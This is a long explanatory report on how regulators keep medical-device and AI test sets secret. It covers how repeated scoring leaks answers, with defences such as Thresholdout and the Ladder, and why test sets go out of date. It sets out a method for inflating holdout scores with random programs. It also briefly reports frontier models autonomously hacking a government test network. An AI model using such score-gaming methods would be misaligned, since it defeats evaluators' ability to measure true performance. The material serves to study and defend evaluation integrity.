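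Airdoc appears to have helped set up the database that NIFDC then used to test the company's product, which is awkward for a sequestered test set. Zhao and colleagues don't specify what Airdoc contributed, and it may never have seen any of the photographs. But even without them, knowing where the labellers drew the line between mild and moderate disease would have helped the company, since a product's score depends heavily on that line.

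The NIFDC test came early in the registration process and did not decide the outcome. A company writes the technical requirements for its product, commissions a laboratory to test the product, and includes the report in its application. Airdoc began its clinical trial, at three top-tier hospitals, only after it had the report. The experts who reviewed the application considered the product's sensitivity and specificity in the clinical stage more important and more convincing than the laboratory results.

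The reviewers also asked Airdoc for information they couldn't get from a laboratory score: evidence that the software would work with every compatible camera and in different kinds of clinic, and justification for its performance targets and reference standard. The company responded with further data and published studies. This is one company's account of one application, but it suggests that in 2020 Chinese reviewers used the secret test as a preliminary check and relied mainly on the trial.

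### What stays on the server

NIFDC keeps its eye photographs on separate servers, so it has to move them to the product for testing. One way is for the developer to supply a server with no internet connection and for the laboratory to load the images from an external drive. The software can then stay on the developer's own hardware, and nothing can send the photographs out during the test.

The risk of a leak comes after the test, if the server goes back to the developer. Screening software may save the photographs it reads, since clinics usually want them in the patient's record. It may also make temporary copies, and a deleted file's contents generally stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Even with no images left, the server might hold a log of the software's answers, from which the developer could estimate how many cases of each kind the test contained.

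Zhao and colleagues don't describe the equipment used for Airdoc's test or what happened to it afterward. A laboratory that uses a developer's server could keep the disks, or wipe them and check that they are blank before returning the machine, so that no test data leaves with it. It could avoid this problem by using its own computer, as NIST does, but it would then have to get each company's product working on unfamiliar hardware.

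Disconnecting a product can also change what the laboratory is testing. Airdoc's application had to explain what data users would upload to the company's cloud platform and what the platform would store. An offline test keeps the photographs off that platform, but it can't show whether the connected version gives the same answers.

China's device regulator has also tried online testing. Li (2020), in *Cutting Edge Tech Developments in China*, describes a pilot platform from a body under the regulator's centre for reviewing applications. It offered performance testing for diabetic retinopathy software on about 15,000 photographs from eight provinces. The operators could assemble smaller sets to suit a product's purpose, such as grading the disease, judging image quality or deciding whether a patient needs to go to hospital.

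Li's account doesn't cover whether a result from the platform counted towards registration, or whether developers could see the photographs. If they could, the test wasn't sequestered. An online service can keep its images secret by running the developer's software on its own machines, but if it sends each photograph to the developer's system for an answer, the developer can save a copy.

### A sealed computing environment at MIDRC

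Kinahan's 2025 slides, *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, describe MIDRC's procedure. A developer submits a request with a finished algorithm and specifies the clinical task and the patients it is for. MIDRC advises on the test and draws a sample to match. It then runs the algorithm in an isolated computing environment and sends one report to the developer and another to the FDA.

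The algorithm runs from a container, which packages a program with the other software it needs. This lets MIDRC run an unfamiliar product without rebuilding the developer's computer system, much as NIST's standard interface does for face recognition. Developers can also practise on MIDRC's open collection, where any problem with file formats should show up. That leaves less reason to debug the software on secret scans.

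The choice of sample matters more here than at NIST or NIFDC, because MIDRC did not build its collection for one particular test. By February 2025 it had taken in 567,397 imaging studies of many kinds. If it eventually sequesters a fifth of them, it will have about 113,000 for testing. A test for one task would use far fewer, since brain scans can't be used to test software for chest X-rays, and a developer may want only adults or only patients with a certain disease.

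Drawing a new sample for each request makes the test harder to memorize, but it also makes rival products harder to compare. MIDRC could solve this by testing rival products on the same sample, but this would mean using those cases repeatedly.

An isolated environment should stop software from sending scans to its developer, so most of the remaining risk lies in the report and advice the developer receives. The example in Kinahan's slides gives only an AUC of 0.82, from which a developer could learn very little about individual patients. The detail in a breakdown by scanner, hospital and type of patient would be much more useful for improving the product, but it would also reveal more about the test.

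It is also unclear whether a developer can keep a poor result from the FDA. The slides show reports going to both the developer and the FDA, but don't specify whether the FDA receives one automatically. If the agency learns of a test only when the developer decides to rely on it, the developer could request several tests and submit only the best result. NIST's rule that every completed test becomes public would prevent this.

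Kinahan's slides don't list any cleared devices that have used the route or the number of completed evaluations, so they show that MIDRC has built the service but not how much the FDA has relied on it. Kinahan also calls the evaluation process "a route for sustainability", which suggests that MIDRC hopes it will help pay for the collection.

### Posting virus samples to developers

The FDA usually leaves testing to companies, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic the companies' own data weren't enough to compare their products. Between February and mid-May 2020, the agency authorized 59 tests for the virus's genetic material based on artificial samples, because developers had little access to patient specimens. *Nucleic Acid-Based Diagnostic Tests for the Detection SARS-CoV-2* explains that the results were not readily comparable because each developer had made its samples from different material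 and the developers had used different units.

The limit of detection is the lowest concentration of virus that a test reliably finds. A test with a high limit will miss people who carry only a little virus. In the spring of 2020, a laboratory choosing between two tests could read a limit of detection for each and still not know which was more sensitive.

The FDA responded with a panel of reference samples, which it started sending out in May. According to FDA's *SARS-CoV-2 Reference Panel Comparative Data*, the panel had five kinds of tube. The first held inactivated SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, at a concentration the FDA disclosed. The other four were blinded, so the developer did not know what was in them. Their contents included MERS-CoV, a related coronavirus that a good test should not detect.

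Developers did the work in their own laboratories, following a protocol from FDA (2020):

1. Dilute the known virus in tenfold steps, using material from uninfected patients, and test each dilution three times.
2. Take the weakest dilution that was positive all three times and test it 20 times. If at least 19 results are positive, that concentration can stand as the limit of detection. Otherwise, repeat the step at a concentration three times as high.
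3. Dilute the blinded samples as instructed and test them, estimate how much virus each contains, and return 30 estimates to the FDA.

For the last step, developers used the number of copying cycles their test needed before it gave a signal. A sample with more virus needs fewer cycles. Developers could plot that number for the known dilutions and use the plot to estimate how much virus each unknown sample contained. The FDA could then compare the estimates with the true values.

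Under this arrangement, developers received the samples without the answers. The protocol forbade any other use of the material, but the FDA could not monitor what happened in nearly 200 laboratories. A developer could have checked the blinded tubes with a rival's more sensitive test, or sequenced the contents to see which virus they held. The FDA's account contains no evidence that anyone did. Still, the safeguard was weaker than NIST's, which doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

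The limits of detection that the FDA published also came mainly from the unblinded tube. Developers determined the limit using virus of known concentration and used the blinded samples to corroborate it.

### What the virus panel revealed

The published detection limits for standard swabs ranged from 180 to 600,000 units per millilitre, so the least sensitive test needed more than 3,000 times as much virus as the most sensitive. All of these products had emergency authorization. One saliva and swab test, from Phosphorus Diagnostics, also wrongly reacted to MERS-CoV in the blinded samples.

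The comparison changed the ranking of the early tests. BioCentury's *Harmonizing limits of detection for FDA-authorized COVID-19 diagnostics* (2020) found that Abbott's ID NOW test fell furthest, with a limit of detection of 300,000 units on the FDA's panel, against 180 for PerkinElmer's test. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because ID NOW takes a dry swab and PerkinElmer's test was measured on swabs in liquid, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the type of swab alone.

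MedTech Dive cites a study that linked a tenfold rise in the limit of detection to a 13% rise in the false negative rate. A test with a poor limit can therefore still be useful, since many infected people carry plenty of virus. A poor limit matters most for people early or late in an infection.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Developers moved between concentrations in threefold or tenfold steps, which is why so many products share a limit of 1,800, 5,400 or 18,000 units. The 19-out-of-20 rule also introduces some chance. A test that detects a given concentration 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of getting 19 or 20 positives, and may then appear three times as sensitive as a similar product that got fewer. Developers also supplied their own patient material for the dilutions.

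Several developers never appeared in the ranking. The FDA had contacted the developers of 197 authorized tests by 9 October 2020 and had sent panels for 181 of those tests by 14 October. At the end of the month it was still waiting for data on more than two dozen. Some results may just have been late, since the FDA asked for them within two weeks and had only recently sent the last panels. The data for a few other tests were impossible to interpret, in some cases because the developer hadn't used patient material.

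The FDA generally made testing against its reference material a condition of authorization, and it named the developers that hadn't returned data. This gave developers a reason to cooperate, but an organization that sends out samples still has to wait for developers to test them. NIST doesn't have to wait because it already has the software on its own machines.

The panel also contained only one strain of the virus and left out recent mutations, including D614G, which might have affected some tests. The FDA warned that the panel was no substitute for testing on patients. The panel did provide a common scale for comparing tests, and the FDA offered the results to help laboratories and patients choose one. The FDA set no minimum limit of detection in the published comparison.

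### Testing antibody kits in government laboratories

Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection in the blood. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes their arrival on the US market in 2020 as a case of too little regulation combined with high consumer demand. The government went further with these tests than it had with the virus panel and ran them itself.

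Developers sent their kits to the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research, which the National Cancer Institute sponsors, or to a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Staff there tested each kit on frozen blood samples and reported the results to the FDA. Much as in NIST's method, developers submitted a product and received a score without holding the samples.

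The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NCI and FNL lead federal effort to evaluate antibody tests for COVID-19* describes a panel of 110 samples, 30 with antibodies to the virus and 80 without. At least two laboratories had checked each one. For the negative samples in one version of the panel, FDA used plasma from before the pandemic. These labels were more certain than doctors' readings of scans, because nobody could have had antibodies to a virus that wasn't yet circulating.

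Old plasma was convenient, but it came from blood banks, which had treated it with an anticoagulant that clinics may not commonly use for antibody tests. The positive samples were also atypical. FDA sorted the 30 in the first version of the panel into four groups by the strength of one type of antibody, IgG. Only one fell in the weakest group, while 22 fell in the strongest two. A kit could do well on these samples and still miss people with a weak immune response.

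The FDA chose the panel's size partly because samples were scarce, and described it as typical for an emergency authorization. But the small panel left a lot of uncertainty about a kit's accuracy. A kit that got all 110 samples right would have 95% Wilson confidence intervals of about 89% to 100% for sensitivity and 95% to 100% for specificity.

Specificity matters most when few people have had the disease. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have been infected, and a kit detects them all. If its true specificity is at the bottom of that interval, which a perfect score on the panel can't rule out, it will also flag about 44 of the 950 who were never infected. Nearly half of its positive results would then be wrong.

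The results nevertheless directly affected regulation. An FDA announcement, apparently reproduced in AMAC's *Food and Drug Administration COVID-19 Updates*, reports the first authorization of an antibody test based on scientific evidence from the government's own validation. The antibody panel helped decide which products could get authorization, whereas the virus panel had compared products that were mostly on the market already.

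It also shows that the FDA doesn't need a laboratory of its own to use a secret test. The cancer laboratory and the CDC ran the kits, several agencies helped supply the samples, and the FDA made the decision. The work could be divided similarly for AI devices, with MIDRC or another data holder in the laboratory's place. Software would be easier to test in one respect, because a scan can be read any number of times, while each antibody test uses up a little blood.

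### The arrangements side by side

The two COVID-19 panels have separate rows because one sent samples out and the other brought products in.

| Arrangement | What the developer hands over | Where the product runs | What comes back | How information could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Encrypted, compiled software | NIST's computers | Public results under the developer's name | Scores for successive versions; crash diagnostics |
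| NIFDC device testing | A finished product | Under laboratory testing, possibly on the developer's own offline server | A report for the registration application | Files left on a returned server; a developer's part in building the set |
| MIDRC evaluations | A packaged algorithm and a description of its purpose | An isolated computing environment | Reports to the developer and the FDA | Detailed results; advice about the test |
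| FDA virus panel, 2020 | Its test results | The developer's laboratory | Public limits of detection under the developer's name | The developer has the samples and could analyse them by other means |
| US antibody panel, 2020 | Test kits | A government laboratory | A performance report to the FDA | Scores and published details of the panel |

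## How repeated testing leaks the answers

A regulator can keep every test case on its own machines, but it still has to tell developers how their products scored, and each score reveals very little, but not nothing, about the test cases. A developer that collects many scores can end up, even without anyone intending it, with a product that looks much better on the secret set than it is.

### Picking the best of many

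Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a product, each of which is right 80% of the time, and the holder tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the highest score will average about 82.5%, two standard deviations above the true figure. A developer that reports only that score will, on average, overstate the product's accuracy by about 2.5 points.

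A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how large this effect can be. For k products and n cases, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2nε²). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of error that covers all k scores at once:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 points for one product, 5.9 points for 27 and 9.4 points for a million. For k products and n cases, it is on the order of √(log(k)/n), so it grows very slowly as products are added. The formula assumes that developers settled on all k products before seeing any of the scores. If they did, a holder could test a great many products on one set without much harm.

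### Learning from each score

In practice, developers look at a score, change the product and test it again. This is adaptive reuse, and it can do far more damage. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe how someone could exploit it with products that know nothing at all. A variant of their method works like this:

1. The developer writes 100 programs that answer yes or no at random. Each one turns the image file into a coin flip by a fixed formula, so it always gives the same answer to the same image.
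2. The holder scores each program on 1,000 yes/no cases. The scores cluster around 50%, and are typically off by about 1.3 points in one direction or the other.
3. The developer reverses every program that scored below 50%. A program that was right on 48.7% of the cases is now right on 51.3%.
4. The final product takes a majority vote of all 100 programs, with a coin toss to settle ties.

On any one of the 1,000 cases, an average of about 51.3 of the 100 votes are now correct, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The product therefore scores about 60% on the secret set, even though the developer never saw an image or an answer from it. On new patients its accuracy is 50%, because it is still guessing at random.

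The gain is roughly √(k/n)/π, where k is the number of scores. Quadrupling k doubles the gain, so 25 scores would give about 55% and 400 about 69%. At NIST's rate of about three scores a year, collecting 100 would take more than 30 years.

Detailed reports make the method much more effective. Suppose the holder gives a separate score for each of 20 scanner models, with 50 cases from each, and the programs can detect the scanner model from the image file. The developer can then reverse each program's answers separately for each scanner. Scores deviate more by chance in small groups, so the same 100 submissions would produce a score of about 87%.

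Hardt and Recht also explain why adaptive reuse is much worse than picking from a fixed list. A score on n yes/no cases can take n + 1 values, and the developer may respond to each with a different next product. After k rounds, the developer could have built any of up to (n + 1)^k products, depending on the scores. Any of them could fit the test set by chance, so the margin has to cover them all. The logarithm of (n + 1)^k is k × log(n + 1), so the margin now depends on k itself rather than its logarithm, and grows roughly with √(k/n).

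Repeated testing can leak the answers even when nobody cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who follows ordinary practice. The analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes/no label. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that the held-out data confirmed, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier.

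The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. But when the analyst scored this one on the same held-out cases, its average accuracy over 100 runs was above 63%. The analyst had already used the held-out cases to help choose the measurements, so those cases could no longer provide an independent check.

This analyst used the held-out data to check thousands of separate measurements, which no outside holder would allow. More realistically, a developer would get one overall score per version. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) simulated that situation for medical software in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* and found that products still became fitted to the test set.

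### Thresholdout

Limiting the number of tests is the obvious defence, but a holder can also reveal less each time. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a product's results on the secret cases with its results on the training cases:

1. Compute the product's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, report the training score.
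3. Otherwise, report the secret-set score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The developer already knows the training score, so step 2 reveals only that the score on the secret set is close to it. The noise hides the influence of any single case. This idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics about people without exposing individuals. Only products whose secret-set scores differ noticeably from their training scores use up the budget, so an honest developer whose two scores stay close can ask a very large number of questions.

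In the random-label simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, and the accuracy it reported was correct to within its 4-point threshold. Dwork and colleagues then gave 20 of the measurements a weak but real connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout had not hidden real patterns along with false ones.

Gossmann and colleagues adapted Thresholdout to the AUC, the usual summary measure for diagnostic software. In their 2018 simulations, it substantially reduced overfitting but made scores slightly noisier. Gossmann, Pezeshk, Wang and Sahiner published further experiments in 2021, which the FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes. They retrained five kinds of learning algorithm over several rounds and tested them repeatedly on the same small dataset. With ordinary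 reuse, the measured AUC rose well above the true one. Thresholdout reduced this bias but again made each reported score less certain.

A mathematical guarantee requires far more cases than these simulations suggest. To be 95% confident that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth, with a budget of one, a holder would need about 1.4 million secret cases under the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem. They don't intend those constants for direct use, and they used looser settings in their own experiment, but a medical holder with a thousand scans would still be relying on simulations rather than proof.

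Thresholdout also needs training cases to compare with the secret ones. NIST doesn't have the training data of the developers who submit to it. MIDRC is better placed, since developers can train on its open collection and its secret cases come from the same hospitals.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for online competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to climb a public ranking. The holder keeps track of the best score it has reported. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set step, the holder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score.

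With a step of one point, a developer whose successive versions score 80.0%, 80.6%, 79.1% and 82.3% would see 80%, 80%, 80% and 82%. The developer doesn't find out that the second version did slightly better than the first, or that the third did worse. Either difference could easily be noise, and the coin-flipping method depends on that kind of noise.

This gives the method much less information. If 100 random programs arrive in random order, only about five of them will set a new record, and requiring a minimum step reduces the number further. The developer therefore learns something useful from only a handful of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3), whatever the developer does. As with a fixed list, the number of submissions, k, appears only inside a logarithm.

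Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so the Ladder also has a version that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each case, and reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. This version was tested against an attack like the one above, on a public ranking based on 4,000 cases. The usual method, which reports every score to five decimal places, gave badly inflated results. The Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce for a list of submissions of the same length, fixed in advance.

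Blum and Hardt show that rounding scores does not by itself stop the attack if the rounding is finer than about 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. For a test set of 1,000 cases, that threshold is 3.2 percentage points, so reporting accuracy to the nearest whole per cent would not stop the attack.

To find out whether the Ladder harms honest entrants, they reran a photo-rating competition from Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, using 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams. A few entries in the top ten swapped places, but the differences between them were too small to be statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants. The rerun can't show much about how well it prevents overfitting, because the original competition had little.

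A developer can get around the Ladder by entering under several names, because each account gets its own sequence of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. NIST's identity checks therefore help keep its scores reliable.

The Ladder suits competitions better than regulation, because competition organizers need to know only each team's best entry, while a regulator needs the score of the version that patients will encounter, even if an earlier version did better. The regulator could keep the full score private and give the developer only the Ladder's output. NIST, by contrast, publishes every result, so rival developers also learn from the scores, and NIST relies more heavily on limiting how often developers can submit.

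### Pass or fail

A regulator has to tell the developer at least whether an application passed. Even that leaks some information about the test set, because the developer will build the next version differently after a pass than after a failure.

There is one possible first product, two possible second products (one for each result of the first test), four possible third products, and so on. Over T tests, the tree of possibilities contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 products, each with its own hypothesis to test. For ten tests, there are 1,023 possible products, although the holder will see only ten of them.

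The formula for a fixed list gives the margin of error in each case, because the whole tree exists on paper before testing starts. These are the margins for ten tests on 1,000 cases, with 95% confidence:

| What the developer learns after each test | Possible products | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten tests are over | 10 | 5.5 points |
| Pass or fail | 1,023 | 7.3 points |
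| The exact score | About 10^27 | 18.1 points |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real errors will usually be much smaller. The table still shows how much a holder gains by withholding the score and reporting only pass or fail. The error bound after ten pass-or-fail rounds is not much larger than for ten products fixed in advance.

The holder still has to make the test harder to pass. Suppose it approves a new version only if there is statistical evidence that it beats the old one, and accepts a 5% risk of ever approving one that doesn't. The plain Bonferroni correction divides that 5% equally among all the hypotheses, so at T = 10 each test is allowed a risk of 0.05/1,023, or about 0.005%. A new version then has to beat the old one by 3.9 standard errors, instead of the 1.6 needed for a single test.

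This protects patients from bad updates but blocks many good ones. To keep an 80% chance of approving an improvement of a given size, the holder would need about 3.6 times as many test cases as for a single test, and few medical test sets could grow that much.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, recover some of the lost statistical power, meaning the chance of approving a version that really is better. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA, though the paper doesn't speak for the agency. The paper first drops the equal shares, so a developer can put more of the 5% on the branches it expects to reach. When a version passes, its share moves on to later tests. A developer confident that every update will pass could put the full 5% on the first test and carry it forward after each pass, but it would have nothing left after a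 failure.

The correction for repeated testing also depends on how similar successive versions are. Two versions that share most of their training data will get mostly the same cases right. If the first fails, the second is then less likely to pass by luck, so the correction can be smaller.

In their strongest method, the developer writes down in advance exactly how it would update the product if it ignored the test results. The holder never formally tests or approves these planned versions, and it reveals nothing about how they perform. It uses them only to work out how much correction the real updates need. The closer the real updates stay to the plan, the less the developer can have learned from the test, and the less correction the holder needs. If the developer followed the plan exactly, the correction would grow roughly with T rather than 2^T.

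### How the corrections performed

Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer trying to exploit a test set of only 100 cases. The original product was already as good as possible, so all 50 modifications made it worse. The developer learned only whether each modification had passed. When the holder applied the same standard to each test without correcting for repeated testing, it approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

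All the corrected procedures kept the risk of a wrong approval within their 10% limit. Part of the 75% comes from the number of tests, since anyone who takes 50 will pass some by luck. But the result still shows that hiding the score is not enough if the pass mark stays the same.

A second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. The developer kept retraining the product on new data, which usually improved it, and could test it up to 15 times on 800 cases.

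| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Plain Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Shares passed on after each approval | 4.5 |
| Shares passed on, allowing for similar versions | 5 |
| Shares passed on, with an update plan | 5.5 |

The final product had an average AUC of 0.80 under the last procedure and 0.75 under the first. Most of the extra approvals came from passing on the shares, which is also the easiest change. The update plan added less and requires the developer to build a second series of products that nobody will use.

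The researchers then used real intensive-care records to update software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, with 500 admissions as the test set. The procedures ranked in the same order, with smaller differences between them, because the software improved quickly at first and then levelled off. The developer in all these experiments was a computer program following a simple rule. A real company might choose its updates more cleverly, or might hardly respond to the results.

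### The FDA's rules for reused cases

The FDA has a practical reason to fund this work. In March 2023 it published draft guidance that would let developers get advance approval for a plan of future updates, then make those updates while the device is on the market. The agency notes on its research page that good medical test sets are hard to collect, so developers will want to reuse the same one for each update.

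For the radiology products covered by its guidance, the FDA discourages reuse and encourages developers to collect new cases for each new or modified algorithm. A developer that wants to reuse cases anyway should show that this doesn't introduce unreasonable bias. The FDA recommends five controls:

- Select the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time.
- Retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
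- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can be used.
- Keep a firewall, so that only the assessment team can reach the data and everyone else sees only summary results.
- Log each use of the data, with who used it, under what conditions and with what result.

Random selection makes the coin-flipping method much less effective. If the holder draws a new sample of 1,000 cases from a collection of 5,000 for each test, any two samples share about 200 cases. The first 100 scores would then help the developer on only a fifth of the final test on average, and the final score would fall from about 60% to about 52%.

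Limiting how often each case can be used means the collection must grow with the number of tests. If each case can appear in five tests, then 100 tests of 1,000 cases each require at least 20,000 cases. The guidance doesn't specify how small the limit should be. Feng and colleagues' work suggests that the right limit depends on the size of the set and on how much the developer learns from each test, so a single limit for all products would be hard to justify.

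The log is part of a wider audit trail, which should also show that no test case got into the training data and that the developer had finalized the algorithm before testing it. It should include results the developer never reported to the FDA. Otherwise, a reviewer could not tell whether a score came from the first attempt or was the best of 27. But the developer keeps the log, so an unrecorded test would be difficult to detect. An outside holder of the test set would know how many times it had run the product.

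The FDA also asks for separate results on reused cases and on cases the developer has never used before. A product that does clearly better on the reused cases has probably become tuned to them. This check is sensible but imprecise. Suppose a product is right on 92% of 800 reused cases and 88% of 200 new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The new cases could also be harder, for example because they come from a different hospital. The FDA acknowledges that intervals for the subsets will be wider, and treats the comparison as indicating a trend.

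### Why public benchmarks have held up

The public test sets that AI researchers have reused for years have held up much better than they would have if scores leaked as easily as the theory allows. Hardt and Recht describe studies in which researchers rebuilt the test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran many published models on the new images.

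Every model did worse on the new set, probably because the new images were harder in some way rather than because the models had overfit to the old ones. The models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. Newer models had had more time to adapt to the old set, so overfitting should have caused them the largest drops. It didn't, and on CIFAR-10 the better models had smaller drops. On a third collection, of handwritten digits, researchers found a batch of lost test images that almost nobody had used and saw no overfitting.

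Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer one explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on the same image 85% of the time, compared with about 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Testing similar models reveals less about the test set's quirks, because a new version is mostly right and wrong on the same images as the old one. In the best-of-27 example, if each pair of versions were right or wrong together on 85% of the cases, instead of the 68% that independence implies, the expected gain from picking the highest score would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.7.

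A larger test set can also withstand more repeated testing. Mania and colleagues calculate that with ImageNet's 50,000 test images, researchers could test 257,397 models fixed in advance and still have 95% confidence that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the similarity between models into account raises that number about fourfold.

Researchers' habits may provide further protection. They mostly publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small differences. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst who uses a test set this way is in effect following the Ladder.

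### When a licence depends on the score

None of those image collections were used to decide whether a company could sell a product, and medical test sets lack several of the features that protected them. Medical test sets are much smaller. With 1,000 cases and the accuracy typical of those ImageNet models, even a single score has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Medical test sets also often have only two possible answers, whereas the ImageNet task has 1,000 categories. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that more categories make overfitting less likely.

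Ordinary developers tend to write similar programs, but a developer who wants to exploit the test doesn't have to. They could submit coin-flipping programs, which are as dissimilar as programs can be. Such a crude attack seems unlikely in medicine, because the FDA asks applicants to describe how their algorithm works, and a vote among 100 random programs would be hard to explain. The resulting product would also be useless, and doctors would presumably notice.

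A pass mark gives a company that narrowly fails a strong reason to try again with a different version. Suppose a regulator requires a measured sensitivity of 80% on 200 diseased patients, and a product's true sensitivity is 78%. The product has about a 28% chance of passing a single test. If a developer submits five equally good versions that make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. If the versions are nearly identical, they will mostly pass or fail together, and the chance stays much closer to 28%.

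The benchmark evidence gives good reason not to worry about an honest developer retesting a few similar versions on a large set, but it only weakly supports allowing unlimited attempts at a small test with a pass mark. Most studies of test-set reuse in medical software so far are simulations. Until someone has compared scores on a regulator's old and new test sets, as researchers did for ImageNet, it seems wiser to fix the number of attempts in advance and raise the statistical standard to match.

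Kaggle's solution may also be worth copying. It splits each test set in two, scoring submissions on one part during the competition and ranking entrants on the other after the competition closes. A regulator could give developers feedback from one part of its collection and base its decision on the other. Splitting the cases equally would make the confidence interval for the decision about 40% wider than using all of them. Whenever a rejected company applied again, the regulator would also have to replace the reserved cases or count the attempt against the developer.

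## How a test set goes out of date and how it is renewed

A holder would have to replace test cases from time to time even if developers learned nothing from their scores. Patients and equipment change, doctors revise what counts as the right answer, and products can become so good that the test no longer distinguishes between them. New equipment requires new cases, a revised diagnosis may require only new labels, and better products require harder cases.

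### When patients or equipment change

The pandemic made some test sets out of date within months. The FDA's 2020 virus panel used a single strain to measure detection limits, though the virus was already changing. Once people started wearing masks, photographs of bare faces couldn't show how well face recognition software would work on masked ones. The slides in Grother (2021), *NIST Quality Evaluations*, list a separate 2020 NIST report on masked faces.

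Medical software can also get worse in use without any change to its code. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study of models for acute kidney injury whose risk estimates drifted over time. A frozen test set can't detect this, because unchanged software will get the same score on the same cases every year, however much the hospital's patients have changed.

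### When the right answer changes

In 2016 an international panel of pathologists decided that one kind of thyroid tumour, until then classified as a cancer, was so unlikely to spread that its name should no longer include "carcinoma". On a test set from 2015, software that follows the new rule would be scored as wrong on every slide of that tumour. If 20 of the 200 cancer slides showed it, a perfect product would have a measured sensitivity of 90%.

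The slides are still usable, so the holder only has to correct the labels. This is easy if the original readers recorded the type of tumour, but slow if they recorded only "cancer" or "not cancer". Similarly, because NIFDC sorts retinal photographs into seven categories, it could change the answer key without anyone rereading a photograph if doctors decided to refer patients with mild retinopathy too. A new definition of mild disease would take more work, because readers would have to go back to the images.

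### When products outgrow the test

Frontier models are the clearest examples of products becoming too capable for a test. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam because models had reached or passed human level on earlier tests such as MMLU and GPQA. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the exam has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it.

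*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of the same name, on which the best model then scored 8%. By April 2025, the top score on the questions without images was 18.57%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. The three figures come from slightly different versions of the test, but that can't explain a ninefold rise.

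A test distinguishes poorly between products that answer nearly every question correctly. Suppose two products score 98% and 99% on 1,000 questions. The second makes half as many mistakes, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from just below zero to about two percentage points, so the ranking could be due to chance. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be due to errors in the answer key.

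The Humanity's Last Exam team has since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, replaced the original with it in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on the new version that month.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has had even less time between versions. Some of its tests are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that network.

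The conditions favoured the models, since the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, within a few generations, models went from failing every attempt to succeeding every time. The test served as a warning, because the institute could conclude that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the two models' hacking ability. But since models now succeed every time, the test can't show how much more capable the next one is.

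Medical products have more room to improve. The ten lung products NIFDC tested missed nearly half the nodules, so that test set can still measure large improvements. Part of the eye set can measure little further improvement, because all five products found at least 93% of the severe and proliferative cases. A regulator can't drop those photographs just because they no longer distinguish between products, since a patient whose severe disease is missed may lose their sight.

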